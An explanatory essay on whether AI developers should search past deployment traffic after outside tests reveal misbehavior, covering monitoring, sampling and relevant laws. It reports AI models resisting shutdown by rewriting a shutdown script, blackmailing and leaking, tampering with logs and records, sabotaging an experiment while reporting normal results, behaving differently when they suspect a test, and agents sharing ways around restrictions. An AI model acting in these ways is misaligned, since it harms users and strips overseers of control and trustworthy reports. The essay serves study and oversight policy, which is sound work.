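# Searching real deployment traffic after an outside finding of misaligned model behavior

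## From a simulated finding to a question about real use

A retrospective review of deployment traffic is a search through stored records of how people have used an AI model, prompted by new information about the model's behavior. The models are large language models, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell as chat assistants and agents. An agent is a model that uses tools to read files, run programs and send messages over many steps until it finishes a task, and one such run is an agent session. Deployment traffic is the conversations and agent sessions of real users and customers, and a transcript is the stored record of one conversation or session.

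Evidence that a model misbehaves often comes from outside the company that developed it. Researchers at a university, a nonprofit or a rival developer put a model already on sale into a simulated situation and report that it deceived its operator, sabotaged a task or kept running after an order to stop. Such a finding shows that the model can behave this way under the test conditions, but not whether it has already done so while working for a customer. Usually only the developer, or a company that runs the model for it, has records that could answer that question. Developers have no common rule for what to do next. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson admitted the AI community has no clear standard yet for reporting misalignment, meaning behavior at odds with what a model's developers and operators intend.

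### How outsiders get a released model to misbehave

An outside researcher normally uses the model as any business customer would, through a paid programming interface that accepts text and returns the model's answer. The researcher writes standing instructions that give the model a role, adds invented documents and a few tools, and sets up a conflict between the assigned task and something else, such as a shutdown order. A language model's output varies from run to run, so one transcript is weak evidence of how often a behavior occurs. Researchers repeat the scenario dozens or hundreds of times and report the share of runs in which the behavior appeared. Reading that many transcripts by hand is slow, so researchers often instruct a second language model, called a judge model, to label them.

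Palisade Research, an AI safety group, used this approach to test whether models accept shutdown. Thorstad (2026) describes the experiment in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran it on thirteen models. Each model worked through a list of math problems, running a small command to get the next one. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next use of the command would start a script that would switch the model off. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems, which some models did by rewriting the script. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

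Those figures varied widely with the prompt's wording. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad reports that Grok 4's rate also fell to 2% once the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance instead rose from 93% to 97% after Palisade introduced a prompt with that phrase, and neither account explains the difference. A Google DeepMind team removed the behavior in three models by explaining how to comply, and separately by giving a reason for the shutdown. Palisade favors the explanation that training by trial and reward taught some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions. Real customers write instructions of varying quality, so a developer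 cannot tell from the test which of these rates, if any, applies to real use.

The second example is a study of blackmail and leaking that Fortune (2025) covered. In June 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models, including its own Claude models and models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model played "Alex", an agent that could read all of a fictional company's email and send messages without approval. In the blackmail scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the agent that day and was having an affair. In the leaking scenario, someone claiming to work for a rival company asked for a military contractor's confidential blueprints.

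The researchers then varied two pressures on the model, the threat of replacement and a conflict over goals. In the goal conflict, the model had instructions to serve American interests while the company was turning toward a global outlook. The table shows how often six of the models took the harmful action, as a percentage of 100 runs per model in each condition.

| Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leaking: goal conflict only |
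|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | about 0 | 99 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0 | about 0 | 44 |

When both pressures were absent, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came in one run of Llama 4 Maverick. The team also designed the scenarios to produce failures. It repeatedly revised its prompts until Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehaved more often, and it closed off ethical alternatives, for example by implying that colleagues had already tried and failed to change the executive's mind. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. In a separate test of 500 runs, the team asked the same model to decide first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. It blackmailed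 in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test.

These results were partly about Anthropic's own product, but they were an outside finding for OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. A competitor had shown that models these companies had released would blackmail or leak information under certain conditions, and had published the code so that anyone could rerun the test. Similar findings have continued to appear. Fortune (2026) described a working paper in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a task that would shut down another AI model if completed. The magazine interpreted the outcome as a sign of an insubordinate streak.

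### "Not seen" in real deployments

Anthropic calls it agentic misalignment when a model deliberately takes harmful actions of its own accord. In the opening highlights of its June 2025 post, Anthropic wrote, "We have not seen evidence of agentic misalignment in real deployments." Further down, it adds that it is not aware of any instance in deployments of its own or other companies' models.

The post describes no search and gives no number of transcripts, period or method. It mentions scanning live use only in a list of options that nobody had yet explored. The sentence would be true whether a company had searched millions of agent sessions with a well-tested method or had never looked.

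The more likely a search would have been to find a case, the more "not seen" should lower a reader's estimate that the behavior occurs in real use. Suppose one real case existed. If nobody searched, it would almost certainly have gone unseen, so "not seen" is almost no evidence that there was no case. If a search covered every transcript and had an 80% chance of flagging a real case, it had a 20% chance of missing this one, so an empty result would be five times as likely if there were no case. "Not seen" is weaker evidence still about other companies' models, because Anthropic does not have their customers' transcripts and could have known only about reported cases.

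A company can tell readers more than this about its search. When Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its models had broken into outside organizations' systems during tests, it reported a scan of 141,000 transcripts. According to ITPro, it later admitted that the scan, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a fourth case. Readers could at least see how large the search was and that it had missed a case.

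The sentence from June 2025 is also out of date. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), a machine-written summary, gives a count of over 300 real-world reports in July 2026, nearly double June's, of AI systems that escaped user control, lied, ignored instructions or acted harmfully. The count comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the blackmail study, describes an earlier case. An agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives a model broad permissions for personal use, submitted code to the matplotlib programming library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. That case became known because the agent acted in public,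 whereas an agent's change to a log file inside a customer's system might go unnoticed.

### Hazards and incidents

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes AI hazards from AI incidents. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines a hazard as an event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An incident is one in which the system has directly or indirectly led to such harm.

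Under these definitions, a test that stays inside its simulation can reveal a hazard but cannot be an incident. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, which attaches machine-written labels to news coverage, classed Palisade's test of o3 as a hazard. According to its entry *OpenAI o3 Model Defies Shutdown Commands and Exposes Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2025), nobody had reported actual harm, but a refusal to shut down could plausibly lead to it in real applications. The labels are not always consistent, and the entry *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) classes coverage of a comparable study as neither a hazard nor an incident. Perset and Aranda also count near misses as hazards, even in real use. An example would be an agent altering a customer's records and an employee restoring them before any harm followed.

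### Where a model runs

"Real use" takes place in several settings, and how much the developer can see differs from one to the next.

- The developer's own app, such as a chat website or a coding tool that people install. The developer runs both the model and the product around it.
- The programming interface, through which other businesses build the model into products of their own. The developer still runs the model but may know little about the product or the person using it.
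- Other companies' clouds. A cloud provider hosts the model and sells access to its own customers under its own contracts.
- Copies of open weights. Some developers publish a model's parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run it without any connection to the developer. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, both in Anthropic's study, are models of this kind.
- The developer's internal use. Staff put models to work on coding and research, sometimes before release. The essay *AIs will be used in “unhinged” configurations* recounts how a model doing ordinary coding tasks inside Anthropic came upon a variable whose name threatened dismissal for anyone who used it for another purpose, and set it anyway.
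- Tests, whether the developer or an outsider runs them. These are not deployment traffic, but the border is porous. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) records that a misconfigured cybersecurity test gave Claude models unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. Outsiders' tests also arrive through the programming interface, so where the developer stores that traffic, a search for the misbehavior may well turn up the very runs that prompted it.

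### An invented example

The developer, test and figures in this example are invented. A developer sells a model that companies use as an agent for office and programming work. Over 90 days, the model runs 50 million agent sessions, about 556,000 a day. An outside group then publishes a test in which the model works for a simulated company. A human reviewer must approve certain steps, and each decision is recorded in a log that the model has permission to edit. In 12 of 100 runs, the model alters the log, for instance by changing a refusal to an approval, and continues its task.

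Lynch and colleagues measured a related behavior in real models, again only in simulation. Their agents worked for a fictional founder who was hiding a payment to himself. GPT-5.5 tampered with the company's records in 13 of 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 1 of 20, as scored by a judge model. The researchers warn against ranking models by these numbers because they had searched for scenarios that produce failures.

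The invented 12% is itself uncertain. Its Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion estimated from a small number of trials, runs from about 7% to 20%. That range covers only chance variation in repeating this one scenario, and customers' sessions are different scenarios. Multiplying 12% by 50 million gives six million falsified logs, which is far too high because very few real sessions put the model in that position.

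The number of altered records in real use depends partly on how many sessions gave the model both a refused step and a log it could edit. If one in a million of the 50 million sessions did, 50 would qualify, and at the tested rate of 12% about six of them would contain an altered record. If one in ten thousand did, 5,000 would qualify and about 600 would contain one. The true rate under customers' own instructions could also be far below 12%, or zero. When the test is published, the developer doesn't know which of these possibilities is true, and the outside group can't tell the developer because it has seen none of the sessions.

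## Reasons for and against a duty to search

In the invented example, the developer has stored sessions that could show whether its model altered customers' logs, and nobody else can check them all. Laws and company commitments determine part of what it must do next. The remaining disagreement is about what a developer owes the people who use its model, how a search would burden them and the company, and how much a simulated scenario reveals about ordinary use.

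### Who can look

The argument for a duty to search begins with developers' access to real conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, explain that developers can sample these conversations to see how often a model fails. Outside evaluators generally can't do this because the conversations are private.

Sheahan and Carroll, two OpenAI researchers, tested whether public conversations could substitute for real deployment traffic. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of OpenAI's models. The researchers had five newer models write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 of these conversations, and used a judge model to count failures. For three of those models, the public data predicted failure rates in real ChatGPT use to within a factor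 of about three on average. Prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most related to agents, such as misrepresenting finished work, than for the rest. Most outside findings of sabotage or blackmail concern agents, so the public data predicts least accurately in the cases where outsiders most need it.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work with its internal systems. OpenAI's list of what they may receive includes unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, but does not mention customers' conversations.

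### An obligation to know

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, makes a more general argument by comparing developers to fiduciaries, people such as trustees who exercise judgment over interests that others cannot protect for themselves. A developer controls how an assistant behaves, and the assistant's design invites users to rely on it over months even though they cannot inspect it. Lange concludes that the developer owes users care, which includes finding out when something is going wrong. On this view, a developer that could detect a pattern of harm but does not has failed in its duty, even if it could not have prevented the harm.

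Lange has in mind harm that builds up slowly, such as delusions a chatbot reinforces over weeks. He does not discuss findings from simulated tests, but his reasoning extends to them fairly easily. Once a test is published, the developer knows which behavior to look for and under what conditions, and can no longer claim it had no reason to look.

Lange bases the duty on long use and growing reliance, which fits a person's regular assistant better than a model that a business calls once to sort invoices. He does not settle whether the duty covers open-weight models that people run themselves. He accepts that a developer need only make reasonable inquiries, but he would not let the developer be the sole judge of what is reasonable. Independent reviewers would examine the developer's cost estimates and be allowed to publish their findings.

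### The price of a search

In March 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argued that a basic search of deployment traffic for covert misbehavior could take less than a week. His estimate assumed that the developer already had tools for privacy-preserving analysis, in which a machine reads the conversations and people see only summaries or totals. He also advised developers to start with their own staff's use of the models. A search of customers' sessions would probably take longer, because the developer would have to comply with many different contracts and investigate what it found.

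Developers already search old conversations for other purposes. OpenAI has used its models to review past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened and assess whether misaligned behavior by the assistant caused the change. It included only users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Once a developer has such a system, searching for one more behavior takes much less work than building the system did.

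### What a confirmed case would change

In *Scheming in the wild*, a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue for collecting real cases of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They say these cases could help researchers form hypotheses to test in experiments, policymakers match safeguards to harms that have occurred, and governments respond to emergencies with measures ranging from meeting with the developer to using emergency powers.

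Customers would benefit most directly from a search. A company that learned of altered approval logs in sessions like its own could compare its logs with backups and stop the agent from editing them. Lange's duty of candor, which requires a fiduciary to disclose facts that people need to protect themselves, would oblige the developer to tell such customers. A simulated result gives them a reason for caution, but it can't show whether their own records are wrong.

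### Are the scenarios too artificial?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues also list five criticisms of scheming tests, some of which come from researchers who ran such tests.

- A model may work out that it is in a test and change its behavior or hide what it can do, so the results are unreliable.
- The scenario may not resemble real use. It may push the model toward unethical output, or lead it to play the part of an evil AI.
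- Some experiments have produced striking anecdotes without testing a hypothesis.
- An experiment may show that a model can scheme when someone deliberately provokes it, without showing that it tends to.
- Experiments cannot establish how common the behavior is in real use, or whether it is becoming more common.

The main argument against a duty to search is that the outside test may have been unrealistic or may have provoked the behavior, so a developer could spend weeks looking for something that only a test can produce. The argument for a duty is that nobody knows how often the behavior occurs in real use, and only records of real use can show this. Shaffer Shane and colleagues favor searching for this reason. In transcripts that people had posted online, they found several behaviors that had previously appeared only in experiments.

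Anthropic acknowledged similar weaknesses in its blackmail study. Its scenarios closed off the kinds of alternative that real work usually offers. The team also placed the important facts close together, which may have led models to treat the executive's affair as something they were meant to use. Anthropic did not expect such situations to be common for the models of 2025.

A year later, Lynch and colleagues wrote that an audit result carries over to deployment only if a similar setup could plausibly arise in real use and the model behaves in the audit as it would outside one.

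One of their own scenarios shows how hard these conditions are to judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a coding agent on a fictional research project and objected to an experiment that the project leader had approved. In 11 of 20 runs it secretly interfered, for example by replacing the experiment's data with zeros and reporting a normal result. The setup is only partly plausible. Many coding agents have broad permissions, but few have supposedly spent two months on a team and lost an argument with its leader.

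Whether the model behaved normally is harder to settle. Gemini remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, and the researchers consider a split this small weak evidence either way. Artificiality can make a test understate a problem as well as exaggerate it, because awareness of a test can hide bad behavior. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals that it was in a test, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%.

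Lynch and colleagues tailored their scenarios to particular models, so a model that did well may not have been tested as hard for weaknesses. Its developer therefore has less reason to be reassured than it might seem.

A match in real records may also have a benign explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating suspicious model behavior, warns against inferring bad intent from a bad action alone and lists alarming cases that turned out to be benign. An agent might change a log because a customer asked it to correct a typo. The customer still needs to know about any unauthorized change, even if the model made an honest mistake. The possibility of a benign explanation therefore affects how a developer should interpret matches, but it is a weaker reason not to search.

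### Privacy, volume and existing monitoring

A retrospective review processes the conversations of people who did nothing to prompt it. Lange, who supports an obligation to know, concedes that the obligation is also a form of power over users, because the developer must build the means to observe them more closely. Those means remain after the search ends. A machine search with narrow criteria intrudes less than staff reading whole conversations, but it still uses people's records for a purpose they may not have expected.

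The number of outside findings is a practical problem for a duty to search. Lynch and colleagues reported four kinds of failure and tested 14 models from six developers. They used Petri, a public tool in which one model plays the people and systems that another model interacts with, so anyone can now produce such findings quickly. A developer that reviewed all its traffic after each finding would have little time for anything else and would process private conversations almost continuously.

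Developers can also point to their existing monitoring. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* describes a system that covers all internal use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and all reinforcement learning used to train its most capable models. OpenAI has said that all developers should monitor their most capable models. If a monitor has already been checking for the behavior, a separate search adds little.

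Whether existing monitoring weakens the case for a duty to search depends on what the monitor covers and what it looks for. OpenAI's system covers only selected external deployments, according to The Tribune. Sheahan and Carroll tracked 19 categories of failure in ChatGPT use, including lying about tools and hiding uncertainty, but none for resisting a stop order or blackmailing a user.

Sampling can also miss rare events. Sheahan and Carroll estimated real rates from samples of roughly 200,000 conversations or more per model. In the invented example, a random sample of 200,000 sessions would be 0.4% of the 50 million. If six of the 50 million sessions include an altered log, the sample has about a 2.4% chance of containing at least one. If 600 do, the chance is about 91%. Routine sampling can therefore provide good evidence about a behavior that occurs hundreds of times but almost none about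 one that occurs six times.

### Positions on neighboring questions

Several public bodies and researchers have taken positions on related questions, but most respond to known incidents or concern monitoring in general. Cumhuriyet's *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti*, a Turkish news report, describes a letter from US Representatives Josh Gottheimer, Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee to the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. They asked for a complete inventory of the companies' models' attempts to access outside systems by October 2. A company could hardly compile that inventory without searching its records, but real breaches prompted the request.

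The White House later required AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. A company can meet that requirement, as reported, only for incidents it knows about.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for outside assessors who work inside a developer and continue during deployment, since some behavior may emerge only in circumstances that training did not cover. It cautions that developers' own reviews may not reliably catch every problem. This argument concerns who should look, and it would apply with or without an outside finding. Lange comes closest to a general duty, but for slow harm to regular users. None of these positions addresses whether a simulated finding about a released model obliges its developer to search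 past use.

### Four points of disagreement

People who accept most of these arguments can still disagree about a particular finding, usually on one of four points.

A developer can often estimate how likely the test conditions are in real use before anyone reads a conversation. The developer in the invented example could count the sessions in which a customer had connected both an approval step and an editable log. A low count would not always be a reason to stop, because staff could examine 50 sessions in a few days if the customers' contracts allowed it. If the conditions appear only in the text, as with emails about an affair, the developer has to search far more private material to find the few relevant sessions.

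Severity depends on what the behavior would do to a customer and whether anyone could undo it. An agent that answers one more math problem after being told to stop does no damage, but one that keeps deleting files after the same kind of instruction may do permanent damage.

A search is more intrusive when it covers more people's records and shows staff more of the text. Searching technical records, such as the commands an agent ran after a stop order, reveals less than searching personal messages.

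Disagreement about existing monitoring is the easiest to resolve, because the developer can test the monitor. OpenAI ran such a test after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Tribune reports that OpenAI ran its upgraded monitoring on a simulation of the incident and found that the monitoring could have alerted staff more than 30 hours before the breach. A developer could likewise run its monitor on the transcripts that outside researchers published. If the monitor misses them, its lack of past alerts is little evidence that the behavior is absent from deployment.

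### A graded duty

These four points support a duty with three levels. It is a proposal that follows from the arguments, not any company's policy.

| Level | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No search | Real sessions do not contain the test conditions, or a monitor that catches the published transcripts covered all the traffic in question | Records its reasons and reconsiders when customers give the model new tools or permissions |
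| Targeted query | The conditions plausibly occur and the behavior could harm someone | Runs a machine search of sessions that meet the conditions, with staff reading only what it flags |
| Full retrospective review | The conditions are common and the harm is severe, or someone has confirmed a real case | Searches all the records it may use since the model's release, looks for variants of the behavior and warns affected customers |

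A more intrusive search needs a stronger reason, so a developer might query command records immediately but delay a query that exposes personal messages. A developer that is unsure how likely the behavior is has reason to count the relevant sessions, not to conclude that it has no duty. If it claims that even a count would be too burdensome, independent reviewers of the kind Lange proposes could check that claim.

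OpenAI and xAI, whose models resisted shutdown in Palisade's test, could search for sessions in which an agent kept acting after a stop order or altered the means of stopping it. Few customers give an agent math problems and a script that switches it off, as the test did, but many tell an agent to stop in the middle of a task. Although models resisted less often under clearer instructions, the search is still needed because many customers' instructions probably don't mention shutdown at all. It could run largely on command records, so it would expose little personal text. Many matches would be harmless, such as an agent finishing a command that was already running, but a single confirmed case in which a model disabled a customer's means of stopping it would justify a full review.

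Whether a developer should search after Anthropic's study depends on the behavior. Blackmail in the study required a threat or a conflict over goals, compromising information about a particular person, and the apparent absence of any other option. That combination must be rare, and searching for it would involve people's private emails. A narrow query is still reasonable because the harm would be severe, although a developer might reasonably do nothing based on likelihood alone. The query should be limited to agents that can send email without approval and to messages that threaten to reveal something.

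The case for a search is stronger for leaking. A conflict over goals was enough to produce it, and Claude Opus 4 leaked documents under each of eight different goals, at rates from 2% to 84%. The request for the documents came from an unverified sender, and real companies often receive fraudulent requests. A targeted query should therefore cover every agent that can read confidential files and write to outsiders.

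The same study included a test in which the model could cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die. Claude Opus 4 did so in 65% of runs. Anthropic called the scenario extremely contrived. Despite the severity of the behavior, a developer has no duty to search conversations if no customer has given a model the power to cancel such alerts. The developer can check this by asking the customers who might have.

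These answers can change as people use models differently. In June 2025, Anthropic expected the risk to grow as companies deployed models more widely. The OpenClaw agent's later attack on the matplotlib maintainer was coercion outside any test, though not blackmail over a secret. A developer that once had grounds for only a narrow query now has a stronger case for a full review if customers run its model with similarly broad permissions.

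## What laws and company commitments require

The graded duty is an argument about what developers ought to do. Laws and company policies require less, and people discussing them often confuse monitoring, investigating and reporting. Monitoring means watching how a model behaves after release, whether or not anyone has complained. Investigating means finding out what happened in a particular case, or whether a particular claim is true. Reporting means telling an authority or the public about an incident the developer already knows of.

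In the invented example, a developer that monitored its agents might have noticed altered approval logs before the outside group published its test. A developer with a duty to investigate would have to check its records after publication, but one with only a duty to report would not have to act until it learned that a real log had changed and that the harm was serious enough to require a report.

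| Rule | Monitor | Investigate | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, as the Code of Practice applies it | Yes | Serious incidents, and risks generally if new evidence undermines the last assessment | 2 to 15 days after becoming aware |
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | Serious incidents | Normally within 15 days of becoming aware |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the developer's own framework promises it | Only if the developer's own framework promises it | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
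| OpenAI's disclosure framework | Tracks cases that staff flag | Cases that staff flag | Aims for 6 or 12 business days in simpler cases |

### The most capable models in the EU

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are roughly the most capable models on the market, and the Act presumes a model is one if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires their providers to evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks (including risks from the models' use), track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. The article does not mention searching past conversations.

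According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these rules have covered newly released models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers can comply by following the Code of Practice, which is voluntary, or by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter with a statement from its lead drafters, who assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

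Under Measure 3.5 of the chapter, signatories agree to conduct "appropriate" post-market monitoring, which means gathering information after release about what the model can do, what it tends to do and what effects it has. A signatory that sells products built on its own model must also monitor the model inside those products. The measure lists eleven example methods, such as collecting user feedback and watching public forums and software repositories. The closest to a search of deployment traffic is privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis of the model's inputs and outputs. Signatories need only take the examples into account, and the measure does not specify how much traffic they must examine or how far back they must go.

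The same measure makes outside findings more likely. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and except in unusual cases they can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. The measure doesn't require signatories to search their traffic after an outside finding.

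Measure 7.6 may have that effect indirectly. Before releasing a model, a signatory gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a Model Report justifying why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification, such as a near miss involving the model or a similar one, or a development suggesting that the earlier risk assessment was materially inaccurate. An update requires a full risk assessment, except for any portions that still hold, and the analysis includes post-market monitoring.

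If the developer in the invented example had argued in its Model Report that the model does not tamper with human oversight, the outside group's test would be a good reason to reopen that argument, and a reassessment could hardly ignore 50 million stored sessions. The developer might instead decide that the test was too artificial to change anything, and the Code initially leaves that judgment to the company. The Code also covers only systemic risks. Every signatory must assess the risk of losing control over a model, which plausibly includes tampering with approvals but probably not misleading one user about a finished spreadsheet.

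Commitment 9 deals with serious incidents and gives signatories some responsibility for finding them. Under Measure 9.1, a signatory considers the monitoring methods above and reviews police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. It must also help customers and users report incidents. A paper describing a simulated log change would come up in such a review, but it would not itself describe a serious incident.

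After a serious incident, Measure 9.2 requires the signatory to investigate the causes and effects and to report related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses, so one confirmed case can lead to a wider search. Measure 9.3 allows 2 days for a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period begins when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement.

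### High-risk systems

Article 72 of the AI Act contains the strongest monitoring language of any rule discussed here. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, to actively and systematically collect and analyze data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetimes. *Post-market monitoring*, an online guide to the Act, describes this as a continuous task, separate from the incident reports that Article 73 requires. Article 73 also requires providers to investigate a serious incident without delay after reporting it.

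These articles would rarely require a model's developer to act on an outside finding. The provider of a hiring system is usually the company that built the hiring product, which may hold few of the records a search would need. An EU amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The National Law Review reported the dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

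### California and New York

*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to companies that train the largest models, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The governor signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES, 2025). Its incident rules require developers to report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature described these as incidents that "have materialized" through use of the models.

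The law's definition of a critical safety incident excludes most of what this kind of outside research finds. Besides several kinds of actual harm, it covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It expressly excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. An agent that falsified a customer's approval log in real use would probably also fall outside the definition, because it deceived the customer and not the developer.

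California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A developer that pledged in its framework to search deployment traffic after a credible outside finding would have to do so, and the state attorney general could seek a civil penalty if it did not. The law does not require developers to make that pledge.

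New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced its signing in December 2025, she said large developers would have to publish safety protocols and report any incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. Neither duty requires a developer to search for incidents.

### What OpenAI has promised

In September 2026, OpenAI published rules for disclosing its models' misbehavior, after a dispute over an episode it had known about but not disclosed. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) describes agents that were supposed only to read from the internet but discovered they could write to an obscure German programming wiki. They made thousands of edits to exchange answers and ways around restrictions. OpenAI treated this as misalignment, not as a security incident, so it did not announce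 it. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties made them public.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared on September 16 alongside six reports of individual cases. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains the procedure. Any employee can flag a possible case, and safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no deadline. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face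 would have counted as a complex case.

Under this commitment, OpenAI's investigation starts when an employee flags something. An employee who read about an outside group's test could perhaps flag it, but neither newspaper mentions OpenAI checking customers' past sessions for the same behavior. OpenAI also warned that the six reports do not indicate how often its models misbehave. In ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admits that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The new procedure may speed up disclosure without making undiscovered cases easier to find.

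OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks business customers' agents for actions that misinterpret the user's instructions, particularly when the agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The system covers requests to supported models through the newer Responses API, but not the older Chat Completions API, where OpenAI says other safety checks still apply. The checks run after the fact, so an agent may finish a harmful action before the system flags it. The guide does not commit OpenAI to search earlier sessions when researchers discover a new kind of misbehavior.

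Without a common standard, disclosures vary between organizations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) compared disclosures of that summer's incidents by Hugging Face and OpenAI, Anthropic, and the UK's AI Security Institute, and found that each gave a different level of detail. OpenAI hopes its framework will be a first step toward an industry standard. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

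### The incentive not to look

The legal deadlines described above begin when a developer becomes aware of an incident, discovers it or determines that it occurred. A developer that doesn't search therefore has less to report, and its deadlines might never start. Suppose a search of the 50 million sessions would turn up six altered logs, one of which had caused serious damage to a customer's property. A signatory of the EU Code that found the case would have 15 days to file a first report. It would then have to investigate and update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it had resolved the incident, and the customer might sue.

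Even without any law, the risk of public embarrassment also discourages companies from searching. Anthropic scanned its test transcripts and then admitted that its models had broken into three organizations' systems. A company that never ran such a scan would have had no such finding to disclose.

The risk that someone else will discover an incident gives developers a reason to search for it. A developer that learns of an incident from a newspaper looks careless or dishonest, and SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents to the state directly. The risk of outside discovery is small for changes inside a customer's own systems, so the incentive not to search is strongest for misbehavior that only the developer is likely to find.

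Some rules reduce the incentive to stay ignorant of incidents. The EU Code's monitoring duty applies before anyone knows of an incident, and Measure 9.1 requires signatories to look beyond the complaints they receive. Measure 9.3 also covers cases where a signatory suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm, so signatories can't wait for proof. One of the Code's recitals, the introductory statements that guide its interpretation, says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also says that information about an incident may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of it, so the company needs to keep track beforehand. These provisions make it harder to plead ignorance, but a developer can still conclude that light monitoring was "appropriate".

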